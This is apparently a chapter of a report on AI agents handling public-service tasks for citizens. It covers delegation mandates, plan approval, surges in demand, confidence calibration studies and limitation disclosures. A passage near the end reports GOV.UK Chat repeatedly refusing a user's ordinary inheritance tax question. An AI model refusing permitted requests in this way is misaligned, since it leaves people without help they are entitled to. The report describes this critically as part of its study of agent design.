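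Some helpers do not need formal authority. Under the guidance, someone who helps a friend fill in an online form is not a representative, because the friend still makes the decisions. By the same reasoning, an agent that drafts Marta's renewal for her to submit is a helper. It needs a mandate once it submits the form itself or collects her records from the office.

### Standards that are still missing

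Tokens and human representation supply most parts of a mandate, but the standards that would let any agency recognise any citizen's agent are unfinished. The US standards institute, NIST, began work on the problem in February 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) requested comments on a demonstration project. It asked, among other things, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action and how to link its identity to a person's.

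The project would start with agents that organisations run on their own systems, where they have more control. Booth and colleagues left outside agents from untrusted sources for a possible later stage. To a benefits office, Marta's personal agent is one of these outside agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and the demonstration was still being planned in November, according to the conference summary for Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

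The European Union starts from a different point because its member states are introducing digital identity wallets, apps that let people prove who they are and share selected official details. The wallets were on track to launch by the end of 2026, according to the OpenID Foundation's *OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and agentic AI* (2026). A wallet could provide the first step of a mandate by showing that the permission comes from Marta, but it doesn't yet provide the rest. In 2025 the EU Digital Identity Wallet's *Architecture and Reference Framework* still listed one person representing another as a topic for future work.

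*AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, traces the gap to EU laws that assume only people and organisations act online. The WE BUILD consortium wants standards bodies to connect wallets with agents, and asks the EU to prioritise pilots and regulate only where strictly necessary. The signatories include employees of Google, Visa Europe and Ericsson, which could benefit from such a system.

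A technical permission also has to fit existing law on representation. The EU is preparing a separate wallet for businesses, which would let a company authorise people to act for it. In June the Council of the EU (2026) added a provision that these authorisations are not intended to affect powers of attorney or legal mandates under national or EU law. Even when software confirms that a company granted someone a permission, national law still largely determines whether that person can legally bind the company.

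The OpenID Foundation is developing a standard way to express that one party acts on behalf of another, which could cover AI agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026) says one of its working groups has also approved a draft for requests that a system can't authorise until something else has happened, such as a user's approval. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* reports that another industry body, the FIDO Alliance, has groups working on how agents prove their identity and make payments, with contributions from Google and Mastercard. Much of this work concerns shopping, but a wrong benefit claim is harder to undo than a wrong purchase, which may be easy to return.

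A government-run agent avoids many of these problems because the state controls both the agent and the office. Under Defra's *Working with AI agents*, the department's guidance for its own teams, an agent never holds passwords or keys, can reach only the data that the signed-in user may see, and needs a person's approval before it writes anything to a system. The state could apply the same rules to an agent for citizens without waiting for an international standard. Citizens would still need a mandate they could read, or they would have to trust the state's account of what its agent could do.

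### Approving a plan

Even under a well-designed mandate, an agent can do the wrong thing without exceeding its limits. The AI Studio at the UK's Government Digital Service studied how people handle this problem with human helpers by interviewing carers, advisers, teachers, birth doulas and charity workers, as Downs describes in *What human agency can teach us about designing agentic AI systems*. The researchers concluded that helpers make it safe for others to rely on them partly by turning vague wishes into separate tasks and planning before they act.

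At Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice on benefits, debt and housing, the team watched advisers print plans and lay them on the table so clients could point to items and question them. At a cancer support centre, staff delayed action to give people time to talk.

The AI Studio turned these observations into prototypes. Downs's *How might AI agents make work visible?* shows one in which each task appears as a separate item. A user who opens "Transfer blue badge", a task about a parking permit for disabled people, can read its description, requirements and consequences, and the reason the agent included it. Other screens show which tasks are waiting, under way or complete.

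*How might AI agents create space for planning before action?*, by Downs, describes another prototype, which separates private planning from official action. A notice on one chat says the conversation stays on the user's device, and a notice on the other says GOV.UK will receive it. Before a plan starts, the user sees what information they are about to share and has to swipe to confirm. This could help people like Marta, who might want to ask what would happen if she took on more hours without appearing to report that she had. But the privacy notice must be true. If the agent sends the private conversation to a company's servers for processing, the notice would mislead people into disclosing more.

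Kowalczyk's *Actions, skills and modes* explains that the studio has also experimented with limiting an agent to a fixed set of actions. If the set contains no action for changing bank details, the agent can't change them, whatever the user types. The team has considered a careful mode for matters such as retirement planning, with extra checks and explanations of legal terms. A government can build these limits into its own agent, but the company chooses the actions for a personal agent, so the office must enforce the limits itself.

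These are early prototypes, and the AI Studio has not published tests of whether they help people understand a plan or catch mistakes. Marta, for example, would have missed the mistake if her agent had shown her a task called "Report new earnings: £1,152 a month" and asked her to swipe. She would have seen that the amount matched her payslip and approved the task, without noticing that the period was wrong.

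A more useful screen would have shown Marta the figure the office would use, £266 a week, next to her old pay of £192. She knows that she works 24 hours at £12, which makes £288, so she would have had a reasonable chance of noticing the difference. Plan approval is likely to work best when citizens can check the result shown in the plan against what they already know. A test could plant this kind of error in both versions of the screen and count how many people notice it.

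Approving a whole plan also interrupts people less often than approving every action, which might reduce reflexive approval. But one swipe then covers many steps, and people may skim past the one that matters. A plan for moving house might list six harmless changes of address and one task that ends a benefit claim, so ending the claim needs its own confirmation.

*Designing for delegation*, by Ad Hoc, a US company that works on government digital services, includes a mock-up of another way to set limits. Users imagine that an agent renewing their business licence finds that their address has changed. They choose whether the agent should stop, update the address after checking with them, or update it and finish the renewal. This concrete question is probably easier to answer than one about "levels of autonomy". But the mock-up uses the answer to set general preferences that could apply across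 government services, and someone who would accept an automatic change of address for a business licence may not accept it for housing benefit. Ad Hoc published the mock-up as a design idea, without test results.

### Agentic flooding and the cost of stricter checks

Agencies have their own reason to want to know which agents are sending requests. AI agents can increase the number or complexity of requests enough to put a service under substantial strain. Schmitz and colleagues, whose list of 84 AI-related surges in demand appeared in August 2026, call this "agentic flooding".

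In a search of 12 countries, an AI model suggested 2,288 services that might have seen a surge in demand. A case made the final list only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and a government body or reputable outside source linked the change to AI. Officials made that link in 58 cases, and only outside sources made it in the other 26.

The list doesn't establish that AI caused the surges, and Schmitz and colleagues don't claim it does. They included only cases in which someone blamed AI. Officials may have blamed it for backlogs caused more by new rules, economic trouble or staff shortages. Only 25 cases have figures over several years, and in some of these the rise began before the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

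Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many sources in different countries and services to have made the same mistake independently. This makes it likely that AI has contributed to some of the surges, but it is weak evidence about any particular one. The same news coverage may have influenced officials, which would make their judgements less independent than they look. But the study misses surges that nobody publicly linked to AI, so the true number could be higher.

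A surge may also come from people claiming what they are already legally entitled to. Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, asked an AI agent whether his council tax band, which determines his local property tax, was fair. It replied that his band was higher than all his neighbours' and offered further steps. He stopped it there, but estimated in Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* that it could have researched, written and submitted an appeal with one click, for about 12p. Loosemore argues that many public services stay affordable only because they are slow and confusing enough to put eligible people off.

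Schmitz and colleagues note that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up. If agents help more eligible people to claim, the department could run short of money even when every claim is honest and correct. Stricter checks on agents would hide this problem by keeping some of those people from claiming.

Governments had responded explicitly in 56% of the cases on the list. In 21 cases they introduced their own AI tools, and in 14 they made requests harder to submit. Australia considered charging for freedom of information requests, and Japanese authorities used IP addresses to block some submissions to a public consultation. Schmitz and colleagues expect such barriers to work, and governments can introduce them quickly, but the barriers most discourage poorer people and those with fewer digital skills. Fees for welfare applications are also illegal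 in many places.

Requiring every agent to carry a strongly verified mandate could have the same effect. Suppose an office receives 10,000 claims through agents, 200 of them from agents without permission. A strict identity check stops 180 (90%) of the unauthorised claims. It also rejects 392 (4%) of the 9,800 genuine claimants, perhaps because they have no passport, no recent phone or a name that differs between records. That is more than two genuine claimants rejected for every unauthorised claim stopped. These figures are invented, and an office should estimate the real ones before deciding how strict to be.

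Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity for the most exposed services because it lets an office limit the number of requests per person and fill in details it already holds. They also list identity checks among the barriers governments used in earlier surges. A check shortens the form for people who can pass it, but it may end the claim for those who can't, unless the office offers another way to prove who they are.

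The people who most need help may also have the most complicated arrangements. Downs's research found that many dealings with government involve several people, such as a parent helping a child or a carer supporting an adult. A system that lets only the claimant appoint an agent, and only through their own phone, excludes someone whose daughter manages their benefits. The UK guidance requires services to let a human representative act for a vulnerable adult.

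Offices can reduce the harm by making checks stricter for riskier actions. An agent needs no mandate to ask about opening hours, but it needs strong proof to change bank details. People without a suitable phone could grant a mandate at a counter or during a call. If a check fails, the office can hold the claim, contact the claimant and keep the original submission date, so that eligible claimants don't lose money because their agent lacked the right credentials.

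## Confidence indicators: how they are produced and how people read them

A valid mandate lets the benefits office accept what Marta's agent sends, but it doesn't show her whether the figures are right. A confidence indicator is a number, label or phrase expressing how likely the agent is to be right. For example, her agent might have shown "99% confident" next to the £1,152 it entered as her monthly pay.

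### What the number refers to

The 99% could be the chance that the agent copied the field correctly, that the office will accept the submission, or that Marta will end up with the correct award. She cares about the award, but the other two are easier to estimate. The agent copied the amount correctly and the office accepted the renewal, so high confidence in both would have been reasonable. Her award was still wrong because the payslip covered only four weeks.

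The chances also differ because small chances of error add up. Suppose a form has twelve fields and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If errors in different fields are independent, the chance that all twelve are right is 0.99¹², or about 89%, so roughly one form in nine would contain an error. With 30 fields, it would be about one in four.

Mistakes tend to cluster. An agent that opens last year's payslip gets several fields wrong on one form without affecting other forms. If an agent gets 99% of fields right on 12-field forms, the share of forms that are entirely right could be anywhere from 88%, if no form has more than one mistake, to 99%, if the mistakes fall on as few forms as possible. An agency therefore can't work out the accuracy of whole forms from the accuracy of single fields, and has to check completed forms.

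Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) point out in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* that one early mistake by an agent, such as choosing the wrong tool, can spoil every later step and still leave the agent highly confident in a wrong answer.

A probability also doesn't show how much harm an error would do. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A score of 99% means the same chance of error for a street name as for an income figure, even though a wrong income could do far more harm than a misspelt street name.

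### How an agent produces a score

In the simplest method, the developer's software asks the model to estimate, from 0 to 100, the chance that it succeeded once the agent has finished the task. This works with any model and costs very little. Its weakness is that the model judges its own work, so it may overlook errors it made, such as misreading a payslip.

Developers can also use the probabilities a language model calculates for each word it writes. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared the two methods on a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI model picks and places it. GPT-4.1's probabilities for its choices averaged 97%, but only 53% of the choices were right. When the researchers asked the same model how likely each candidate piece was, its confidence in the piece it had placed averaged 55%.

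Another method runs the task several times and counts how often the results agree. Disagreement is a useful warning, because agents are inconsistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each test task five times under identical conditions and found that agents often failed tasks they were able to solve. But agreement can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time. If the agent treats every payslip as monthly, all ten runs will produce the same wrong figure, £1,152, and the score will be 100%. Each run also has to stop before submission, or the office would receive ten renewals.

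A separate model can instead estimate confidence from the record of everything the agent did. Zhang and colleagues condense the word probabilities from every step into 48 measurements, such as how uncertain the first step was, whether confidence rose or fell, and how many steps the agent took. They then fit a simple formula to past attempts with known outcomes and use it to turn a new attempt's measurements into one confidence score. They chose a simple formula because it can learn from a few hundred examples and makes it possible to see which measurements matter.

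The best method in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) reads the numbers a model computes internally when it settles on each action, and learns which patterns tend to come before success. This requires access to the model's internals, which a government hosting an open model has but a charity renting a company's closed model usually doesn't.

Finally, a developer can correct any of these scores against past results, which is called recalibration. If forms with a score of 90% have turned out right only 70% of the time, the agent shows 70% for the next form that scores 90%. This works only if the past results record the outcome the score is meant to predict. An office accepts or rejects a renewal quickly, but it can take months to discover a wrong award, and it never discovers some of them. If the developer recalibrated on acceptances, Marta would see an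 accurate chance of acceptance and could easily mistake it for the chance of a correct award.

### How to measure a score

A score is well calibrated if the stated chances match the results, so that 80% of the renewals with a score of 80% turn out right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts the cases into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between confidence and results in each group, and averages the gaps:

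Calibration error = sum over all groups of (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |share right − average confidence|

The Brier score looks at each case separately. It counts a right result as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared distance between the confidence and the result:

Brier score = sum over all cases of (confidence − result)² ÷ number of cases

Lower is better for both, and 0 is perfect.

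Marta also needs a score that would be lower if her own renewal were wrong than if it were right. Researchers call this discrimination, meaning the ability to tell right cases from wrong ones. They measure it with AUROC, or ranking score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right case has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A ranking score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

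The table compares four invented indicators on the same 100 renewals, of which 80 lead to the correct award.

| Indicator | What it shows | Calibration error | Brier score | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, too high | 95% for every renewal | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Flat, accurate | 80% for every renewal | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Sorted, too high | 99% for 80 renewals (76 right) and 90% for 20 (4 right) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
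| Sorted, accurate | 95% for the same 80 and 20% for the same 20 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.88 |

For the sorted indicator that is too high, the calibration error is 0.80 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.70, or about 0.17.

The flat 80% is perfectly calibrated but can't help Marta check her form, because she would see the same number whether her renewal was one of the 80 good ones or one of the 20 bad ones. The sorted indicator that is too high has the worst calibration error in the table but contains far more information. Recalibration would turn it into the sorted, accurate one. Recalibrating the flat 95% would only produce the flat 80%, because every renewal would still get the same number.

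### How well agents predict their own success

Agents have often been badly overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks, most of which required changes to several files, to agents running on three models. A second agent running on the same model then reviewed each finished attempt and estimated the chance that it was correct.

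| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |

The gaps are this wide partly because the tasks were hard. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time, its average confidence can exceed its success rate by at most five points. But a claimant still needs a warning when the agent gets a form wrong, and warnings were rare in the experiment. Across all models and methods, 62% of the confidence estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher.

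The estimates were no more informative when Kaddour and colleagues asked for them during the work. Confidence fell as the task went on in 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's, but it fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. Agreement between models did not make the forecasts reliable either. Before the work began, all three models made the same forecast of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, and the shared forecast was right only 13% of the time.

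Telling the reviewing agent to look for faults, instead of asking whether the work was correct, helped more. It reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude and from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct, but the fix failed. The fault-finding reviewer had noticed that the program would still leave the new item out of its output, and gave the fix 25%.

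For GPT, though, the new instruction lowered the scores of good and bad work by about the same amount. Ordinary recalibration did better, with an error of 0.01, but neither method improved the ranking. The ranking score rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini, but these gains could be chance because Claude solved only 27 tasks and Gemini only 22. A fault-finding reviewer might still suit Marta's case, because looking for ways £1,152 could be wrong gives it more reason to check the pay period.

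Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general research tasks and simulated airline customer service, and asked each agent to rate its own work when it finished. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination had improved on the customer service tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

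The airline test is the closer match to a public office, because its agents change records and issue refunds under written rules. Their most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The test had only 26 tasks, since earlier researchers had found faults, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the original 50. The agents looked better calibrated on the corrected set, because the old key had counted some of their correct, confident answers as mistakes. A benefits office that tested an agent against the office's past decisions could also count correct answers as mistakes if some of those decisions were wrong.

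In the puzzle experiment, the models made more mistakes and reported more uncertainty when Poelitz and colleagues made a person's instructions vaguer. When the researchers added pieces that looked like the right one, mistakes rose from 19% to 50%, but the reported uncertainty barely changed. The models were almost as confident when they switched to a look-alike as when they had chosen the correct piece. A four-week payslip looks very much like a monthly one, so the agent's uncertainty might not have risen in Marta's case either.

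Confidence scores that don't rely on the agent's own report do better, mostly on calibration. On a set of very hard exam questions, Zhang and colleagues' formula cut the calibration error from 0.66 for the agent's stated confidence to 0.03, but the ranking score rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. On simpler factual questions, the calibration error fell from 0.12 to 0.07 and the ranking score rose from 0.66 to 0.75. An AI judge decided which answers were right, and it disagreed with human experts in 5% to 10% of the cases the experts checked, so the labels aren't accurate enough to support a calibration error as low as 0.03.

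Mammen and colleagues' methods were better at separating success from failure. They tested three small open models on operating system commands, database queries and short programs. Confidence scores based on word probabilities had ranking scores between 0.45 and 0.70, while the method that reads the model's state at each action reached 0.65 to 0.84. In all nine combinations of model and task, one of their two internal methods beat Zhang and colleagues' approach. But they trained and tested each method on the same kind of task, so the results don't show whether a method trained on certificate requests would work on payslips.

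Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the agent itself to report better estimates. The agent attempted each task six times and stated at every step how likely it was to succeed. For each estimate, the training program gave a reward of 1 minus the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome. This reward is highest on average when the agent reports the true probability. In a simulated household, this kind of training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate.

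Hathidara also trained the agent on recorded attempts in three simulations: the household, text-based games and an online shop. Its ranking scores rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. However, a formula based only on how many steps the agent had taken and how much it had written scored 0.79–0.86, and matched or beat the trained agent in two of the three simulations. After Hathidara removed the influence of those two factors, the trained agent scored 0.63–0.81, still well above the untrained agent.

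In the live tests, the trained agent mainly became better at recognising tasks it was likely to fail. It had more difficulty telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. An agent with only the first skill could warn Marta before she delegates that it often gets changes of income wrong, but it couldn't reliably tell her that it had got hers wrong. The main model in this work was also small, and nobody has shown that the training works on real forms.

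### How people read the indicator

Even an accurate confidence score helps only if people understand it and use it well. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that meant. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so they didn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

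In the team's survey of 1,000 American AI users, 77% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about a legal matter, and 72% said the same about financial decisions. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways respondents checked its answers. They more often searched online or read the sources.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, right or wrong, about plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some saw no indicator. Others saw a high or low confidence label under the answer or in a separate bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a phrase such as "Plant experts agree". All participants rated how accurate the answer seemed and how much they would trust the chatbot, before and after learning whether the answer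 was right.

The indicators had small effects. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. Initial trust was highest with labels and lowest with percentages, though several interviewees had preferred percentages. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. A right answer raised trust by about half a point and a wrong one lowered it by 1.4 points, with the largest drop when a wrong answer had been marked high-confidence.

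Designers should not choose a label just because people trusted it more. Warren and colleagues displayed high and low confidence on both right and wrong answers, so the indicators gave no information about accuracy and readers had no good reason to follow them. The experiment measured how much a display changes people's opinions, but it couldn't show whether an accurate indicator improves their judgement.

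In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) recorded how 192 people, nearly all of them graduates, answered eight hard medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open the AI's links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each argument for and against the answer, or red shading on uncertain words.

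People who saw the diagram checked less. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no display, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They didn't agree with the AI more often, so they may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. Shading words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The single bar changed neither agreement nor checking, but made people slightly less sure of their own answers. None of the displays made people more accurate, and every group answered between 62% and 66% of questions correctly.

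Better scores might have led to better decisions. Villavicencio and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, an older model, and didn't limit the questions to those on which its uncertainty scores were accurate, because they wanted to reproduce what such systems show. The questions were also so hard that many people who searched still got them wrong. Even so, the diagram is a reason for caution with benefit forms. A screen that scores each part of Marta's claim might look so thorough that she doesn't open the payslip.

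People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score if they find out each time whether the AI was right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people saw an AI's guess about which colour had the most dots, together with its confidence, and judged whether the guess was right. At first, people took a confidence of 50% to mean about a 65% chance that the AI was right. When the AI was overconfident, people judged its guesses correctly 55% of the time in the first ten of 50 rounds and 87% of the time in the last ten. When the scores were reversed, so that high confidence meant a likely mistake, 44% of people never learned to use them.

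The participants got feedback after every round. If Marta renewed twice a year, 50 rounds would take her 25 years, and after most of them she might never learn whether the award was right. In the trivia competition, where players also got quick feedback, Gor and colleagues found that the AI's confidence didn't strongly predict whether players switched to its answer.

In the experiment closest to Marta's position, Poelitz and colleagues asked 210 people to judge recorded moves in the puzzle from the point of view of the person giving instructions. Most couldn't see the board, so they had to decide whether to accept an action based on a description of it, like a claimant who never sees the office's calculation. The researchers varied what each group saw.

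| What people saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's usual message | 79% | 78% |
| Message plus an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description plus warnings that the researchers placed on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description plus warnings based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The AI's usual message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

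With the usual message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. An exact description helped considerably, and warnings on about half of the wrong moves helped more. But the researchers could place those warnings only because they knew the answers. When warnings were placed using the AI's own uncertainty, people rejected more correct moves and were worse at separating right from wrong than people who had only the description. In this study, the AI's uncertainty predicted its mistakes no better than chance.

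The choices were hypothetical, so nobody faced the consequences of choosing a wrong piece. The other experiments on displays also used hypothetical choices, and none involved a government task.

### What to show Marta

The puzzle study best supports a description Marta can check, such as a plan showing the weekly pay the office would use. The screen could also show the dates on her payslip next to the period the form asks about. This display needs no confidence score, so it also works when the agent is confidently wrong.

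A warning next to one field is worth adding if tests show that it appears mainly on forms with mistakes. Some of the best-targeted warnings may come from ordinary software rules. Software can multiply Marta's hours by her pay rate and convert the result into a monthly figure of £1,248, which doesn't match the £1,152 on the form. The warning could then read, "This payslip seems to cover four weeks. The form asks for a month." Such a rule catches only mistakes that somebody anticipated, but the citizen knows exactly what to check.

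Warnings based on a weak confidence score could do harm. Poelitz and colleagues calculated that if people were warned whenever the models' uncertainty was above its usual level, the warnings would flag 57% to 68% of the models' wrong choices and 41% to 48% of their correct ones. Suppose an agent handled 1,000 renewals, got 50 wrong, and flagged 60% of the wrong ones and 45% of the correct ones. It would flag 30 wrong renewals and about 430 correct ones. Only about one warning in fifteen would point to a mistake, so claimants would probably learn to dismiss them all.

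There is little evidence to support showing Marta a single percentage for her form. People read such numbers in conflicting ways, the numbers barely changed what people thought of an answer, and no way of displaying them improved accuracy in the medical experiment. If a service publishes a figure, it should specify the event the figure describes and base it on past results, such as "Of the last 1,000 renewals after a change of hours, 940 led to the correct award." This wording should make people less likely to think the agent has already checked their form, although none of these experiments tested it. The figure would help Marta decide whether to delegate the task, but not whether this form is right.

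It is better to show no indicator when the score can't separate good forms from bad ones on the task, because an indicator can then change how much people trust the agent without helping them find mistakes. The same is true when a form or rule is so new that there are few results to check the score against, or when the only results are acceptances. Someone who orders an income certificate doesn't need an indicator either, since they can check the certificate itself. A score that is too weak to display may still be useful within the system, for example as one of several signals that the agent should stop and ask a person.

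## Telling citizens what the agent cannot do

A limitation disclosure is a statement of what the agent can't do and how it tends to go wrong, whereas a confidence indicator applies to one answer or one form. Marta's agent could show 99% confidence next to her pay and still warn her that it often mistakes four-week payslips for monthly ones.

### What a disclosure can cover

An agent's scope is which services it handles and which authorities' rules it covers. GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's tool for answering questions, uses only GOV.UK guidance, according to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025). It can't search other official websites or see what people have entered in government services, according to the privacy notice in Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025). It could tell Marta how to report new earnings, but it couldn't look at her claim or read her local council's website.

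An agent can also make mistakes well within its scope, so a disclosure needs to cover typical errors. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which publishes tax guidance, tried GOV.UK Chat on common tax questions in May and described the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). Its staff asked whether someone who gives a house to their sister owes capital gains tax, a tax on the profit from an asset. The tool answered no, but the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax.

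Data use covers what the agent reads, keeps and passes on. The government keeps GOV.UK Chat history on its servers for 12 months, even if people clear it from their phones, which they may not realise. It will also share data if the law requires it to, including to prevent fraud. People should know this before they ask a hypothetical question about undeclared work.

Citizens also need to know whose interests the agent serves. A government-run agent belongs to the state that pays their benefits, and it may not be instructed to tell them when a refusal looks wrong. A company that runs an agent might earn more if the agent recommends a paid service instead of a free one.

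Finally, a disclosure can state which legal duties remain with the citizen. According to *Government launches AI chatbot*, by the UK consumer organisation Which?, anyone who acts on a wrong answer from GOV.UK Chat still owes the right amount of tax and may face a penalty. Marta likewise must report her income correctly whether she or an agent fills in the form.

A bad disclosure for her task might look like this:

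> This smart assistant makes managing your benefits simple. AI can make mistakes. Please check all information carefully. By continuing, you accept our terms and privacy notice.

Each sentence may be true, but Marta learns nothing about her own claim. A better version, for a personal agent from an invented company called Tilia, could read:

> This assistant can report new earnings and renew your housing benefit claim. It can't tell you whether a decision is right or challenge one for you. It sometimes enters four weeks' pay as a month's pay, which you can check by looking at the dates on your payslip. If they cover four weeks, the monthly figure should be higher. For example, £1,152 for four weeks is £1,248 a month. The assistant reads your current claim and the payslips you upload. Tilia, the company that runs it, charges you £3 a month and keeps your payslips and claim for 30 days. The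 benefits office receives only the form, and does not run or check the assistant. You are responsible for giving the office the right income, and you may have to pay money back if the figure is too low. If you're unsure, you can phone the office before you send the form.

Tilia could write the second paragraph only if it had compared completed forms with payslips and counted the errors. The bad version requires no testing, which may be one reason such warnings are common. The better version is several times longer, and many people would skip it if it appeared all at once. Marta needs to know the scope before she delegates, the data rules before she uploads anything, and the payslip problem when she uploads a payslip.

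### How GOV.UK Chat's warnings changed

In the Government Digital Service's (GDS) first pilot of its generative AI tool, with 1,000 invited users, some people dismissed the risk of wrong answers because they trusted the GOV.UK name and the duty of care behind it, according to *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). But the tool had invented a few answers, and GDS judged at the time that its answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK.

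Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes more specific misunderstandings found in later research. Some users thought an answer could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly. Others thought answers couldn't be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. Some expected to spot any mistake themselves. This last belief is risky because a mistake like the one in the capital gains answer would look reasonable to anyone who didn't already know the rule.

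The GOV.UK Chat team first put a short warning on the start page and then tried a separate page headed "before you start", but neither worked well enough. It then moved the warnings into the chat as a series of messages, timed so that users could read each one before the next appeared. Users had to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more". The team used the messages to explain that AI can state false information confidently, and described this as a limitation of all generative AI so that people wouldn't think it was unique to GOV.UK Chat.

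After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood the main point of the messages, that the tool's answers could contain inaccurate information. GDS reported that this was much higher than in previous tests, but it had worded the earlier question slightly differently, so it's unclear exactly how much of the gain came from the new design. The team had also changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show whether the timing, the explanation or the choice of buttons mattered most.

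The version in the GOV.UK app is shorter. Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes three opening screens with one message each: what the tool is for, that it can make mistakes and users should check its answers, and how it uses their conversations. The team also condensed three introductory messages in the chat into one to suit small screens. The 80% figure comes from the longer version, so it doesn't show that app users understand the warning equally well. The opening screens leave out whose interests the tool serves, and users learn from the terms and conditions that they are responsible for checking its answers.

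GOV.UK Chat also discloses limits while answering. According to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), when official guidance covers only part of a question, the designers prefer a partial answer that discloses the gap, or no answer, to a misleading one. This puts the warning where it applies, but a refusal may leave people stuck. A writer for Which? asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate and received two bare refusals. On the third attempt, the tool suggested rephrasing the question, then refused the rephrased version too. A citizen in that position needs the name of a service or person who can help.

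Where a caveat appears in an answer also matters. LITRG asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay a winter heating payment. The tool began with a clear "No" and only later suggested checking total income, which determines whether the payment must be repaid. Someone who also had a part-time job could stop reading after the first line and wrongly conclude that they had nothing to repay.

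### The "check this answer" links

Under each answer, GOV.UK Chat links to the pages it used. The first prototypes listed these sources to show the team which pages the tool had chosen. In testing, users followed the links when they wanted more detail or reassurance, and the team turned the list into a feature called "check this answer". This suits a tool that answers questions. A user who opened the page on gifts and capital gains tax could have found the mistake in a few minutes.

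Links to sources can raise trust even in people who never open them. The Government Digital Service (GDS) found that users treated the source pages as a mark of credibility, and its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reported that they appreciated being able to check answers easily. Neither finding shows how often users checked.

Studies of other AI tools suggest that most people don't check the sources. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over about 22% of ChatGPT's references and clicked on about 12%, the highest rates of any system tested. Satisfaction remained high even with systems whose references were less accurate. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found from browsing records that people very rarely opened the sources in Google's AI summaries. They clicked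 on ordinary results in 15% of searches that produced no summary, and less often when there was one. We can't tell from these records whether the summaries caused the difference, because Google may show summaries for questions that need less reading.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined what people typed after an AI gave them an answer they could check. In 28.7% of about 369,000 replies, people asked for support or disputed the answer. This probably understates how often people check, because the records don't show whether someone opened a link or looked elsewhere. The people who shared these conversations may also not be typical. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address, so people often had no link to open.

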